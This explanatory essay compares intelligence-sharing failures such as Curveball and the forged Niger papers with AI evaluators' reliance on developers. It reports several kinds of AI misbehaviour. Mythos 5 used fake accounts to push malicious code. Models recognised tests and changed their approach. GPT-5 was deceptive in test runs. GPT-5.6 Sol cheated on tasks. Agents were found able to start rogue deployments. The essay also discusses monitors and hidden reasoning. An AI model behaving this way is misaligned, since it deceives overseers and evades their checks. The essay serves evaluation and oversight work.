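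Intelligence liaison is cooperation between different countries' intelligence services, which may swap reports, share listening posts or run operations together. Services accept its risks mainly because a partner can reach people and places that they can't. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, a 2019 briefing for the US Congress, lists several successes. In 2010, for example, Saudi Arabia passed on word of an al-Qaeda plot to bomb cargo planes, and officials in other countries intercepted the bombs.

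Countries that share intelligence usually want something in return, though it may not be intelligence. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh notes in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that Britain kept sharing intelligence with the Americans after the Second World War partly because it hoped for help with atomic weapons. Disputes over other matters can end these arrangements. When the Trump administration suspended security aid to Pakistan in January 2018, Pakistan ended its cooperation on counterterrorism intelligence.

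Many intelligence-sharing agreements contain a third-party rule, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on without the supplier's permission, even to a body that oversees the recipient. US agencies have hundreds of agreements with foreign services. These agreements are generally classified and not legally binding.

This secrecy makes it hard to hold a partner to its word. According to Walsh, a supplier can cheat by inventing or altering intelligence, withholding whatever might lead the recipient to act against the supplier's interests, or exaggerating how good its sources are. The recipient often can't tell, and it would have to reveal secrets to accuse its partner in public, so the partner's reputation rarely suffers. A service that wants to keep receiving reports has a further reason not to complain. The CIA went on using Curveball's reports for years while the BND refused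 to let it question him.

Dependence tends to grow over time. Intelligence services save money by dividing work between them, but Walsh points out that this also makes a break more damaging, because a network of agents in one country is little use for watching another. In the 1970s, US agencies relied heavily on SAVAK, the Shah of Iran's intelligence service, which contributed to their failure to understand the unrest that overthrew him. In the 1990s, they chose to leave parts of the world to foreign partners to save resources. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a congressional inquiry cited "excessive reliance on foreign liaison services" as one reason the agencies had no good sources of their own inside al-Qaeda. Sims (2006), in *Foreign Intelligence Liaison*, argued that the United States should balance its dependence on partners with new investment in its own collection.

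### Where the comparison fits

Developers get something in return for giving AI safety institutes access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, so a company that grants access gets skilled testers it doesn't have to employ. It may also get a favourable result to quote. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and added that METR's testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment".

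If a developer wants outside approval, evaluators have some bargaining power, but not much, because the developer can choose among them. Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but it could still cite METR.

The third-party rule has a close counterpart too, since developers normally decide which of their unpublished facts an evaluator may repeat. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to share such models without this secrecy. However, two colleagues working on different developers' models may be unable to compare notes, and each could miss a problem that the other has already seen.

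The evidence that institutes avoid embarrassing developers is mixed. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. AISI would have kept that disagreement private if it cared above all about its access.

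The weakest parallel is the loss of an agency's own ability to collect intelligence. US agencies cut back sources and skills they already had. The institutes are about three years old and have never been able to examine an unreleased model without permission, so they have had no such ability to lose. But an institute that organises most of its work around early access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI does, has less time to develop tests that don't require permission.

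### Where it doesn't

An institute with access can question the model itself, whereas the CIA could only read translated accounts of what Curveball had told the Germans. The institute can repeat a question a hundred times, change the wording, and compare the results with the developer's. Once the model is on sale to the public, thousands of other people can do the same, and a false claim about its abilities would probably soon be exposed.

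The comparison with Curveball is therefore poor for questions about what a model can do, if the institute has tested it properly. It is much better for questions that only the company can answer, such as how it trained the model, what its staff use unreleased models for, and whether anyone has tried to steal them. For these, the institute relies on the company's statements and whatever documents the company provides.

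The institute is worse off than the CIA was in one respect, because a developer is describing its own product and conduct, and the verdict may affect its sales. The BND wanted to avoid embarrassment, but it was passing on a stranger's story and had little to gain from whether Iraq had biological weapons.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR is not a government body, but it needs the same companies' cooperation and has been unusually frank about how this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

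Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

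The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation. This time it sent the companies a draft a week before publication, told them this was a notice, not a request, and made minor edits after they commented.

METR also let any company withdraw for any reason, without METR telling the public, until the company had approved the use of its unpublished information. Companies with bad results have the most reason to withdraw. For example, if one in five developers that joined had something alarming in its records, and half of those withdrew while all the others stayed, alarming cases would fall from 20% of the developers that joined to 11% of those in the report. The report could then give readers too favorable an impression of the industry even if every sentence in it were true.

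There is no sign that any company left. But METR also names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and Amazon is not in this report. The two most likely worked together on a separate project, but because companies could leave silently, a reader can't confirm this from what METR has published.

The timing of the exit option also gave the companies leverage. A company could withdraw at any point until it approved its disclosures, including while it was arguing with METR over a redaction. An evaluator in that position has to weigh publishing one more detail against losing a quarter of the participants.

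METR allowed each company to redact or anonymise any unpublished information about itself. It noted a redaction in the report only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called "a subjective judgment call". At the top of the report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. That statement is useful, but companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those gaps. METR also admitted to setting a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because it needed good relationships with the companies.

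METR admitted that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim about a company when the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful author would drop such a claim, so the effect on METR's conclusion about risk is probably small. But METR had less reason to remove equally weak and marginal claims in a company's favour, so the details that remained may make the companies look somewhat better than everything METR collected would.

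The public report also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on abilities or safety. This is a minor loss for the public but a serious one for a government, which may have ten specialists and need to know which developer to send them to. The private reports that METR wrote for each company may contain the answer, so an official who relies on the public report should ask the companies for them and record any refusal.

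METR is funded by donations, so none of this came down to money in the usual sense, but the companies do give it access and free use of their models. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. It stands by the report's conclusions and has called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose. It also told readers what kind of information was missing, so they could correct for it, at least roughly.

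### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 AISI discovered that keeping a developer's goodwill might not be enough to secure access. The US government had already begun to control who could use American models. In June Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline, days after launching them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI restricted its own new model to approved customers at the administration's request. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

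Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its testing before release. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving similar US organisations access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model.

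On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

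The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That concern is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also quotes a senior official's blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had missed, so either US agencies finished with earlier models in time for AISI to test them before release, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

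On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that neither the companies nor the president's representatives had immediately responded to questions. Narayan was preparing to say in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, so he evidently didn't think AISI's access depended on his silence.

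The interruption lasted about six weeks if it began with Mythos 5.1. AISI could still test Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models once they were on sale, but only with the access customers had, with the safeguards on. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had restricted that model to approved partners. Neither Butcher nor Reuters reported whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1 since.

### Depending on foreign companies

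A government that relies on foreign developers also needs the goodwill of their home government. Nothing AISI did for Anthropic could have protected AISI's access. It regained that access through a minister's diplomacy, and another dispute could end it again. Pakistan's response to the loss of American aid is an extreme example of how quickly a government can use cooperation as leverage. A government that quarrels with Washington over trade or AI regulation should plan for the possibility that its testers will lose access at the same time.

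Waiting for the American results would have been a poor substitute for AISI's own access, because CAISI no longer published its evaluations and Britain would have depended on whatever the US government chose to share. Instead of questioning the source directly, AISI would have read a partner's summary, roughly as the CIA relied on German intelligence reports about the informant Curveball.

The episode also shows how easily an analyst can misread a refusal. On 9 September the news looked like a snub from Anthropic, and a reader might have wondered what the company had to hide. By 25 September there was a much more innocent explanation for the company's part in it. Anthropic had given a clue in its launch announcement, which said it was working with the US government to widen access. An analyst who records that a developer withheld a model should also record who requested this, if that has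 been disclosed.

Walsh's account of intelligence liaison suggests why Britain had so little leverage. He argues that states often manage the risk of cheating through hierarchy, in which a stronger partner supplies money or protection and in return supervises the weaker one. The United States had this arrangement with West Germany's new intelligence service in the early Cold War, which American officials helped manage directly. The US government is in a somewhat similar position with American AI companies because it can block their exports. Britain's AISI receives evidence from the companies but has no comparable power over them.

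### What cooperation makes possible

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that goodwill produces knowledge that a hostile regulator would never get. The METR pilot supports them, since four rival developers voluntarily gave METR access to their best internal models and those models' private reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this depth of access allowed METR to state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

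Goodwill also brings in evidence that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems because an Anthropic employee suggested it. A regulator with legal powers could have demanded the company's monitoring records, but people who know a system's weaknesses tend to volunteer them to someone they trust.

This reply is convincing about what an evaluator can learn, but less so about what the evaluator can then tell others. A government needs both, because ministers have to defend their decisions to people who haven't seen the evidence. Companies also decide when to cooperate, so they may withhold information just when a result looks bad. Governments rarely have to choose between friendship and hostility. The Americans got on well enough with West German intelligence while supervising it closely. Later, they had a friendly relationship with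 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, but no right to question its source Curveball, whose claims about Iraqi weapons proved false.

### Safeguards to write into an agreement

Walsh describes several ways for states to limit cheating when they share intelligence. They can specify exactly what each side will supply, demand some of the raw information behind a partner's conclusions, and agree on penalties. An institute can adapt these measures to its dealings with a developer and add terms based on METR's pilot and the British dispute, though each has drawbacks.

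| Term in the agreement | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A list of what the company will supply for each model, including the version without safeguards and a minimum number of days | The company quietly giving less each time | The company may agree only to a short list and treat it as the maximum |
| A right to see transcripts and rerun a sample of the company's own tests | Selective or mistaken summaries | Staff time, computing power and tighter security at the institute |
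| A fixed period for the company to comment, with no veto over publication | The company blocking or delaying bad news | The company may share fewer secrets in the first place |
| Narrow categories of redaction, and a count of all redactions in the published report | Gaps that readers can't see | Longer negotiations, and a count may hint at what is missing |
| A public notice whenever a company withdraws, without reasons | Silent exits | Some companies may refuse to join |
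| Advance permission to share results with named agencies and partner institutes | The third-party rule keeping a warning from people who need it | More people hold the secret, so a leak is more likely |
| A duty to say promptly whether a refusal came from the company or from its government | Blaming the wrong party | The home government may forbid the company to answer |
| Loss of joint research or other benefits if the company breaks the terms | Promises with nothing behind them | The institute gives up work that it wanted to do |
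| Different staff to manage the relationship and to write the findings | Authors softening a finding to keep the peace | Small teams have few people to spare, and the authors will know the company less well |

Public notice of withdrawal looks like the most worthwhile term to ask for, because it reveals no trade secrets and would have removed the doubt about who stayed in METR's pilot. If a company refuses even that, the institute has reason for caution before testing starts. Penalties are the hardest term to make credible, because the institute usually needs the model more than the company needs the institute. When AISI lost access in September, its only strong response was to say so publicly, which it could do without any agreement.

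## Checking whether corroborating reports are independent

An institute that can't get enough access to test a company's claim will look for another source that supports the claim. That support is weak evidence if the source got its information from the company. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. One claim reaches readers through several channels, and they count it as several sources. The three people who seemed to back up Curveball misled analysts in different ways, but the clearest case of circular reporting from the same period concerned uranium.

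### Uranium from Niger

In October 2001 the CIA circulated a report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The report came from a foreign intelligence service that journalists later identified as Italy's. Two more reports from the same service reached American analysts early in 2002, and one included what the service said was the text of the sales agreement. The October 2002 estimate mentioned a possible deal for up to 500 tons, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and called such claims "highly dubious".

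Other governments seemed to agree with the Italians. In September 2002 Britain published a dossier claiming that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In November a French official told American diplomats that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger. President Bush cited the British claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

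By then the United States had papers that supposedly recorded the deal. An Italian journalist had given copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the US passed them to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, the following February. The inspectors soon recognised them as forgeries. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office eleven years before its date. The CIA later concluded that the foreign service's original reports had drawn on the forged papers. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, American officials learned in March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on them too.

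The Italian reports, the French assessment and the papers therefore had a single origin, but each would have reassured an analyst who doubted the others. An analyst who wondered whether the Italians had been fooled would have found that France agreed with them, and one who wondered whether the papers were genuine would have found that they matched the earlier reports, which was inevitable because they shared an origin.

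The British claim is harder to judge. In July 2004 an inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, concluded that it had been "well-founded". The committee reasoned that Iraqi officials had certainly visited Niger in 1999 and that several sources had told Britain they went to acquire uranium. It found this credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. Britain had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it bought any. Britain also didn't have the forged papers when it made its assessment, so the committee thought the forgery did not undermine that assessment.

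Butler was right that a forgery discredits only the reports that drew on it. But his committee's last point shows only that the British had not seen the papers, and their sources may still have seen them. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had reported in 2003 that MI6 had two sources, one of which relied on documents, so it's fair to ask where those documents came from. Outsiders couldn't find out, because Britain didn't name its sources. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said Britain had not shared the intelligence with the United States either.

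Butler also judged whether the claim was reasonable at the time, not whether it was true. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. An American analyst in January 2003 should have recorded the British claim as a possible confirmation of unknown origin, and asked France where its information came from before counting the claim as corroboration.

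### How the loop forms around an AI model

Circular reporting about AI can happen without anyone forging evidence. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a model to test and answers the evaluator's written questions. The evaluator relies partly on those answers to reach a conclusion, which the developer quotes in its system card. A government assessment then cites both the card and the evaluator. A minister who reads the assessment sees the developer and an outside evaluator agreeing, although a false answer from the developer could have misled both the evaluator and the government.

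METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 shows how much an evaluator's conclusions can depend on such answers. METR worked on the evaluation for three weeks. According to OpenAI's summary in the GPT-5 system card, METR tentatively reached four conclusions about gpt-5-thinking, based on its own tests, the model's written reasoning and background information from OpenAI. OpenAI didn't match each piece of background information to a conclusion, but its account makes the connections in the table below fairly clear.

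| METR's conclusion | What METR measured or read | What it took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model was unlikely to make AI researchers more than 10 times faster | It had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no technique or tool that would drastically raise the scores |
| It was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its abilities, or to sabotage AI development | An automated check of 789 test runs found no clear evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose | Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning |
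| It was unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means surviving and spreading without human help | The same software tasks | The same assurances as for the first conclusion |
| All this would probably stay true of a somewhat better model | The result fitted the long-term trend | The abilities METR measured were what OpenAI would expect from the growth in its training compute |

METR's conclusions about research speed and rogue replication would probably have held even if OpenAI had made a mistake in its answers. GPT-5 fell so far short of the abilities that would raise either concern that it would still have fallen well short if some technique had doubled its scores. The conclusion about deception depended more on those answers. A model's reasoning is good evidence of its intentions only if training hasn't taught it to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text, and only OpenAI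 knew how it had trained GPT-5. METR thought a model would need an unlikely leap in ability to fake the results without anyone noticing, but it ruled out such a leap partly because of what OpenAI had told it.

OpenAI was fairly open about METR's reliance on its statements in the GPT-5 assessment. It published a table of METR's key assumptions beside "example assertions from OpenAI supporting them". But it also wrote that METR had reached its view after "requesting and reviewing" background information, and a hurried reader might take "reviewing" to mean checking. Three months later, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a similar table, and METR warned more plainly that it had "not independently verified these statements" and had assumed they were true. METR said its GPT-5 assessment relied on the same kinds of evidence.

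One of OpenAI's assurances to METR was that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. It made sense for METR to ask, since OpenAI might have had an alarming result of its own. But because METR relied on the answer, METR's conclusion was no longer a fully independent check on OpenAI's opinion.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's GPT-5 report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included the specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions, but an outsider can't judge how firmly OpenAI worded its assurances.

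### What METR has changed

METR now discloses much more about its dependence on developers, but that dependence varies by project. METR published the report on its early 2026 pilot with four developers without asking them to approve it. In June, though, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff again had to approve the text. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

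In October Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic didn't veto or redact it. METR's November study of research speed used records and interviews instead of written answers, and METR could say where Anthropic's redactions mattered. An analyst should still treat that study as dependent on Anthropic.

### Sharing a mistake without sharing a claim

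Two evaluators who have never read each other's work can still be wrong for the same reason if they rely on the same input. The most basic shared input is the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but each ran its own tests, so a scoring error at one institute would not have affected the other's results. If Anthropic had sent both institutes a faulty version, both sets of results would have been wrong.

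During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR on 11 November 2025 which version to treat as final. The next day it told METR that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests, which METR did. If OpenAI hadn't noticed the bug, every outside tester with that version could have reported the same misleading scores.

Developers also share test questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the three most common sets is a virology test by SecureBio, which also evaluates models for Anthropic. Shared questions let an analyst compare companies, but if the questions had leaked into training data, several companies' models would look more knowledgeable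 than they were. If the questions didn't cover some skill that a weapon-maker needs, several companies would miss it.

Tools can spread errors in the same way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. Such a guide can save testers a lot of time, but if it contained a poor choice, everyone who followed it would underestimate the model. METR had found that the set-up can matter a lot. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max running with METR's software could do work that takes people about 2 hours 40 minutes, but with Codex it managed only work that takes them less than an hour. The two task sets differed slightly, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

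Some evaluators also check a company's models with other models from the same company. METR searched GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance with a monitor built on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and later checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a monitor built on GPT-5. The GPT-5 monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning, but related models may have the same blind spots. When METR's staff read some of GPT-5's reasoning, they found that the model sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach. Having people read a sample is an easy way to add a check that doesn't rely on the same developer's models.

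### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator can affect what the public hears without changing any results. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it chose testers it expected to be fair or ones it expected to be lenient. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023 and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve were partnerships, and the other three covered models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download.

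Anthropic said in October 2026 that, to be independent, its evaluators should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The three organisations it has named as evaluators have quite different relationships with it.

METR takes no payment for evaluations. It reported raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could withstand losing any one company's goodwill. But its research and engineering, as well as its evaluations, use the access and free model usage that developers provide. If Anthropic cut it off, METR would lose much of its most interesting work, which, on a strict reading of "operationally", is a kind of dependence.

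SecureBio contributes specialist knowledge of biology. Its conclusions about one company's model may be quite independent of that company, but they are less independent of results from other companies that use its virology test. If SecureBio and a rival developer both report that a model is strong in virology, an assessor should check whether they used the same questions.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture could survive without the contract, so it probably isn't financially dependent on Anthropic in the narrow sense.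 But it sells AI projects to businesses, so a damning report on Claude would be awkward for both companies. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding for evaluators would be better, but that no such system existed yet.

Financial auditors face the same problem, since the companies they audit choose and pay them. But auditors have professional rules and can lose their licences. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

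Donations can also link an evaluator to a developer in a way that is easy to miss. The non-profit evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The money came without conditions, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations. But the Anthropic donors can presumably give more when the company's shares are worth more, so even sincere donations give Transluce some interest in Anthropic's success. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it publishes these revenue percentages every year. Other evaluators could easily publish theirs.

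People carry assumptions between organisations too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and AISI recruited its research director, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. These moves are hard to avoid, because few people outside the companies know how to test their models. Former employees might protect an old employer, but the greater risk is that they will worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones.

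METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks these ties are disqualifying and argues that under the rules for accountants, METR might have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. He also objects that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

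Gyges is right about authority, but the argument about bias is weaker. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February and August risk reports, which an evaluator too friendly with the company would be unlikely to do. Social ties are more likely to affect decisions that leave no trace, such as which questions to drop or how hard to push against a redaction. It therefore seems sensible to put more trust in METR's measurements than in the absence of criticism on a given point.

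### Drawing the arrows

An analyst can find most of these connections with a pencil and the claim table:

1. Write down one claim and list every report that supports it.
2. Draw an arrow from each report to everything it relied on, including the model version, the test questions, the tools and any written assurances. Use a dotted arrow for money, free usage and staff ties.
3. Where arrows from two reports lead to the same input, ask whether an error there could have made both reports wrong about this claim. If so, merge the reports and count them as one.
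4. For any reports that remain, ask whether the second would have been different if the first had been false. If the answer is no, or nobody can tell, merge them.

The last question matters because not every shared input is a problem. Two institutes that test the same released model share an input, but if the model is dangerous, both are likely to notice. In the Niger case, Italy and France would have reported the same thing whether or not Iraq had tried to buy uranium, because both relied on the same forged papers. What Britain reported might have depended on whether Iraq had tried, since part of its evidence concerned a visit that really took place.

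The GPT-5 system card is more than a year old, but it describes the outside testers in enough detail to show how the method works. The table covers five of them. Pattern Labs is a security company that tests hacking skills, FAR.AI is a non-profit that does safety research, and Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards.

| Outside tester | Main result | Arrows to OpenAI | The tester's own contribution |
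|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Unlikely to automate research, mislead researchers or survive without human help | Model, reasoning, written assurances | Software tasks and scoring |
| Pattern Labs | Limited help to a moderately skilled hacker; solved none of the 4 hard challenges | Model | Hacking challenges |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive in about 4% of test runs, against 8% for the older model o3 | Model, a version without safeguards, limited view of the reasoning | 26 tests of deception |
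| FAR.AI | No method got high-quality dangerous answers past every safeguard | Model with its safeguards | 80 hours of attacks in one week |
| Gray Swan | 277 successful attacks in 28,367 attempts | Model with its safeguards, and OpenAI's check on which attacks its monitor would have blocked | The attackers |

All five results depend on a model that OpenAI supplied. If the company had given its testers a weaker version than the one it released, all five would be unreliable. Judging by the card, that doesn't seem to have happened, so the analyst can go through the claims one by one.

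OpenAI and METR tested GPT-5's research ability on different tasks. If OpenAI had underestimated the model, METR would probably have seen much better performance, so METR counts as a separate source. For hacking, Pattern Labs also counts as a separate source because it used its own challenges.

METR and Apollo both looked for signs of deception in GPT-5's reasoning. Apollo is an independent source on how often the model behaved deceptively in Apollo's tests. But the two are not independent sources on whether GPT-5 had hidden intentions, because if training had taught the model to keep its real aims out of its reasoning, neither would have seen them there.

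FAR.AI tested the safeguards by attacking the whole system, and would probably have noticed if it were weak. Gray Swan's attackers provided outside evidence that the model itself failed to resist about 1% of attempts. But the reassuring claim that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 attacks OpenAI examined comes from OpenAI itself.

The five outside evaluators therefore provide only one independent source for each of four claims, about GPT-5's research ability, hacking, deceptive behaviour and safeguards, and none for the claim that training didn't teach it to hide its reasoning. An assessment that described the model as "confirmed safe by five external evaluators" would be misleading, because the evaluators examined different things.

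METR couldn't get a reliable measurement in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. When METR counted the cheating as failure, the model could handle tasks that take people about 11 hours. Counting it as success raised the figure above 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

METR still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, mainly because of the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been wrong, METR could easily have reached the same conclusion. An analyst should therefore count METR's and OpenAI's reports as one source for that conclusion.

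Two reports can look independent because a company has changed its name. Pattern Labs is now Irregular, the contractor that misconfigured the hacking exercises for OpenAI and Meta in 2026, so an assessor who cites Pattern Labs on GPT-5 and Irregular on a later model has consulted the same company twice. Separate organizations may also share information. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, so an official who finds that METR and the AI Office agree should ask whether the Office got its view from METR.

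## How far to discount a narrow and interested source

Once an analyst has merged the reports that share an origin, a claim about an unreleased model often rests on one source, the company that built it. The company has a stake in the answer but may be the only party that knows it. Analysts lose evidence they can't replace if they ignore the company's claim, but they risk repeating the mistake US agencies made with Curveball if they take it at face value. Analysts can use probability theory to work out how much weight to give the claim.

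### What one report is worth

A report supports a claim only to the extent that the source would have been less likely to make the report if the claim were false. If a developer would call its model safe whatever its tests showed, the statement is no evidence of safety, even if it is true.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report favors one hypothesis over another. It is the chance of receiving the report if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the second is true. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which draws on research he took part in as a CIA analyst, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds before the report by this ratio to get the odds after it.

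In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is above some danger threshold. The developer then reports that the model is below it. The analyst judges that the developer would report "below" with probability 0.95 if the model were below the threshold and 0.40 if it were above. A false "below" could come from testers who didn't push the model hard enough or from staff who described a close result too generously. Outside reviewers have found signs of both in real reports.

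1. Turn the 20% into odds: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four.
2. Find the likelihood ratio: 0.40 ÷ 0.95 = 0.421.
3. Multiply: 0.25 × 0.421 = 0.105.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.105 ÷ 1.105 = 9.5%.

The same sum is easier to picture with 1,000 models, 200 above the threshold and 800 below. The developer reports "below" for 80 of the models above the threshold and 760 of those below it. Of these 840 reassuring reports, 80, or 9.5%, are wrong.

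The reassurance halves the chance of danger, but nearly one in ten such models would still be above the threshold. An analyst who started at 50% instead of 20% would end at 30% after the same report. It helps to give the ratio as well as the final figure, so that readers who disagree about the starting point can redo the calculation.

A report also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. Zlotnick gives the example of the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, which could have been sincere in June but out of date by August. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July, so by October it was weaker evidence about whatever models the company was then using.

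### A second report

Suppose another tester that is completely independent of the developer and has the same error rates also reports "below". The analyst multiplies the odds of danger by 0.421 again, and the chance of danger falls from 9.5% to 4.2%.

Suppose that the other tester simply repeats the developer's answer with probability 0.7, and otherwise makes an independent judgement. If the model is above the threshold, the chance that the tester agrees with the developer's false "below" is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.40) = 0.82. If the model is below it, the chance of agreement is 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.95) = 0.985. The ratio is 0.82 ÷ 0.985 = 0.83, so the chance that the model is above the threshold falls only from 9.5% to 8.1%. A fully independent report would have reduced it by nearly four times as much.

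Most disagreement about a developer's report will be over the 0.40. The table shows the effect of changing only that number.

| Chance that the source reports "below" when the model is above | After the developer's report | After an independent second report | After a second report that repeats the first 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.20 | 5.0% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
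| 0.40 | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.70 | 15.6% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

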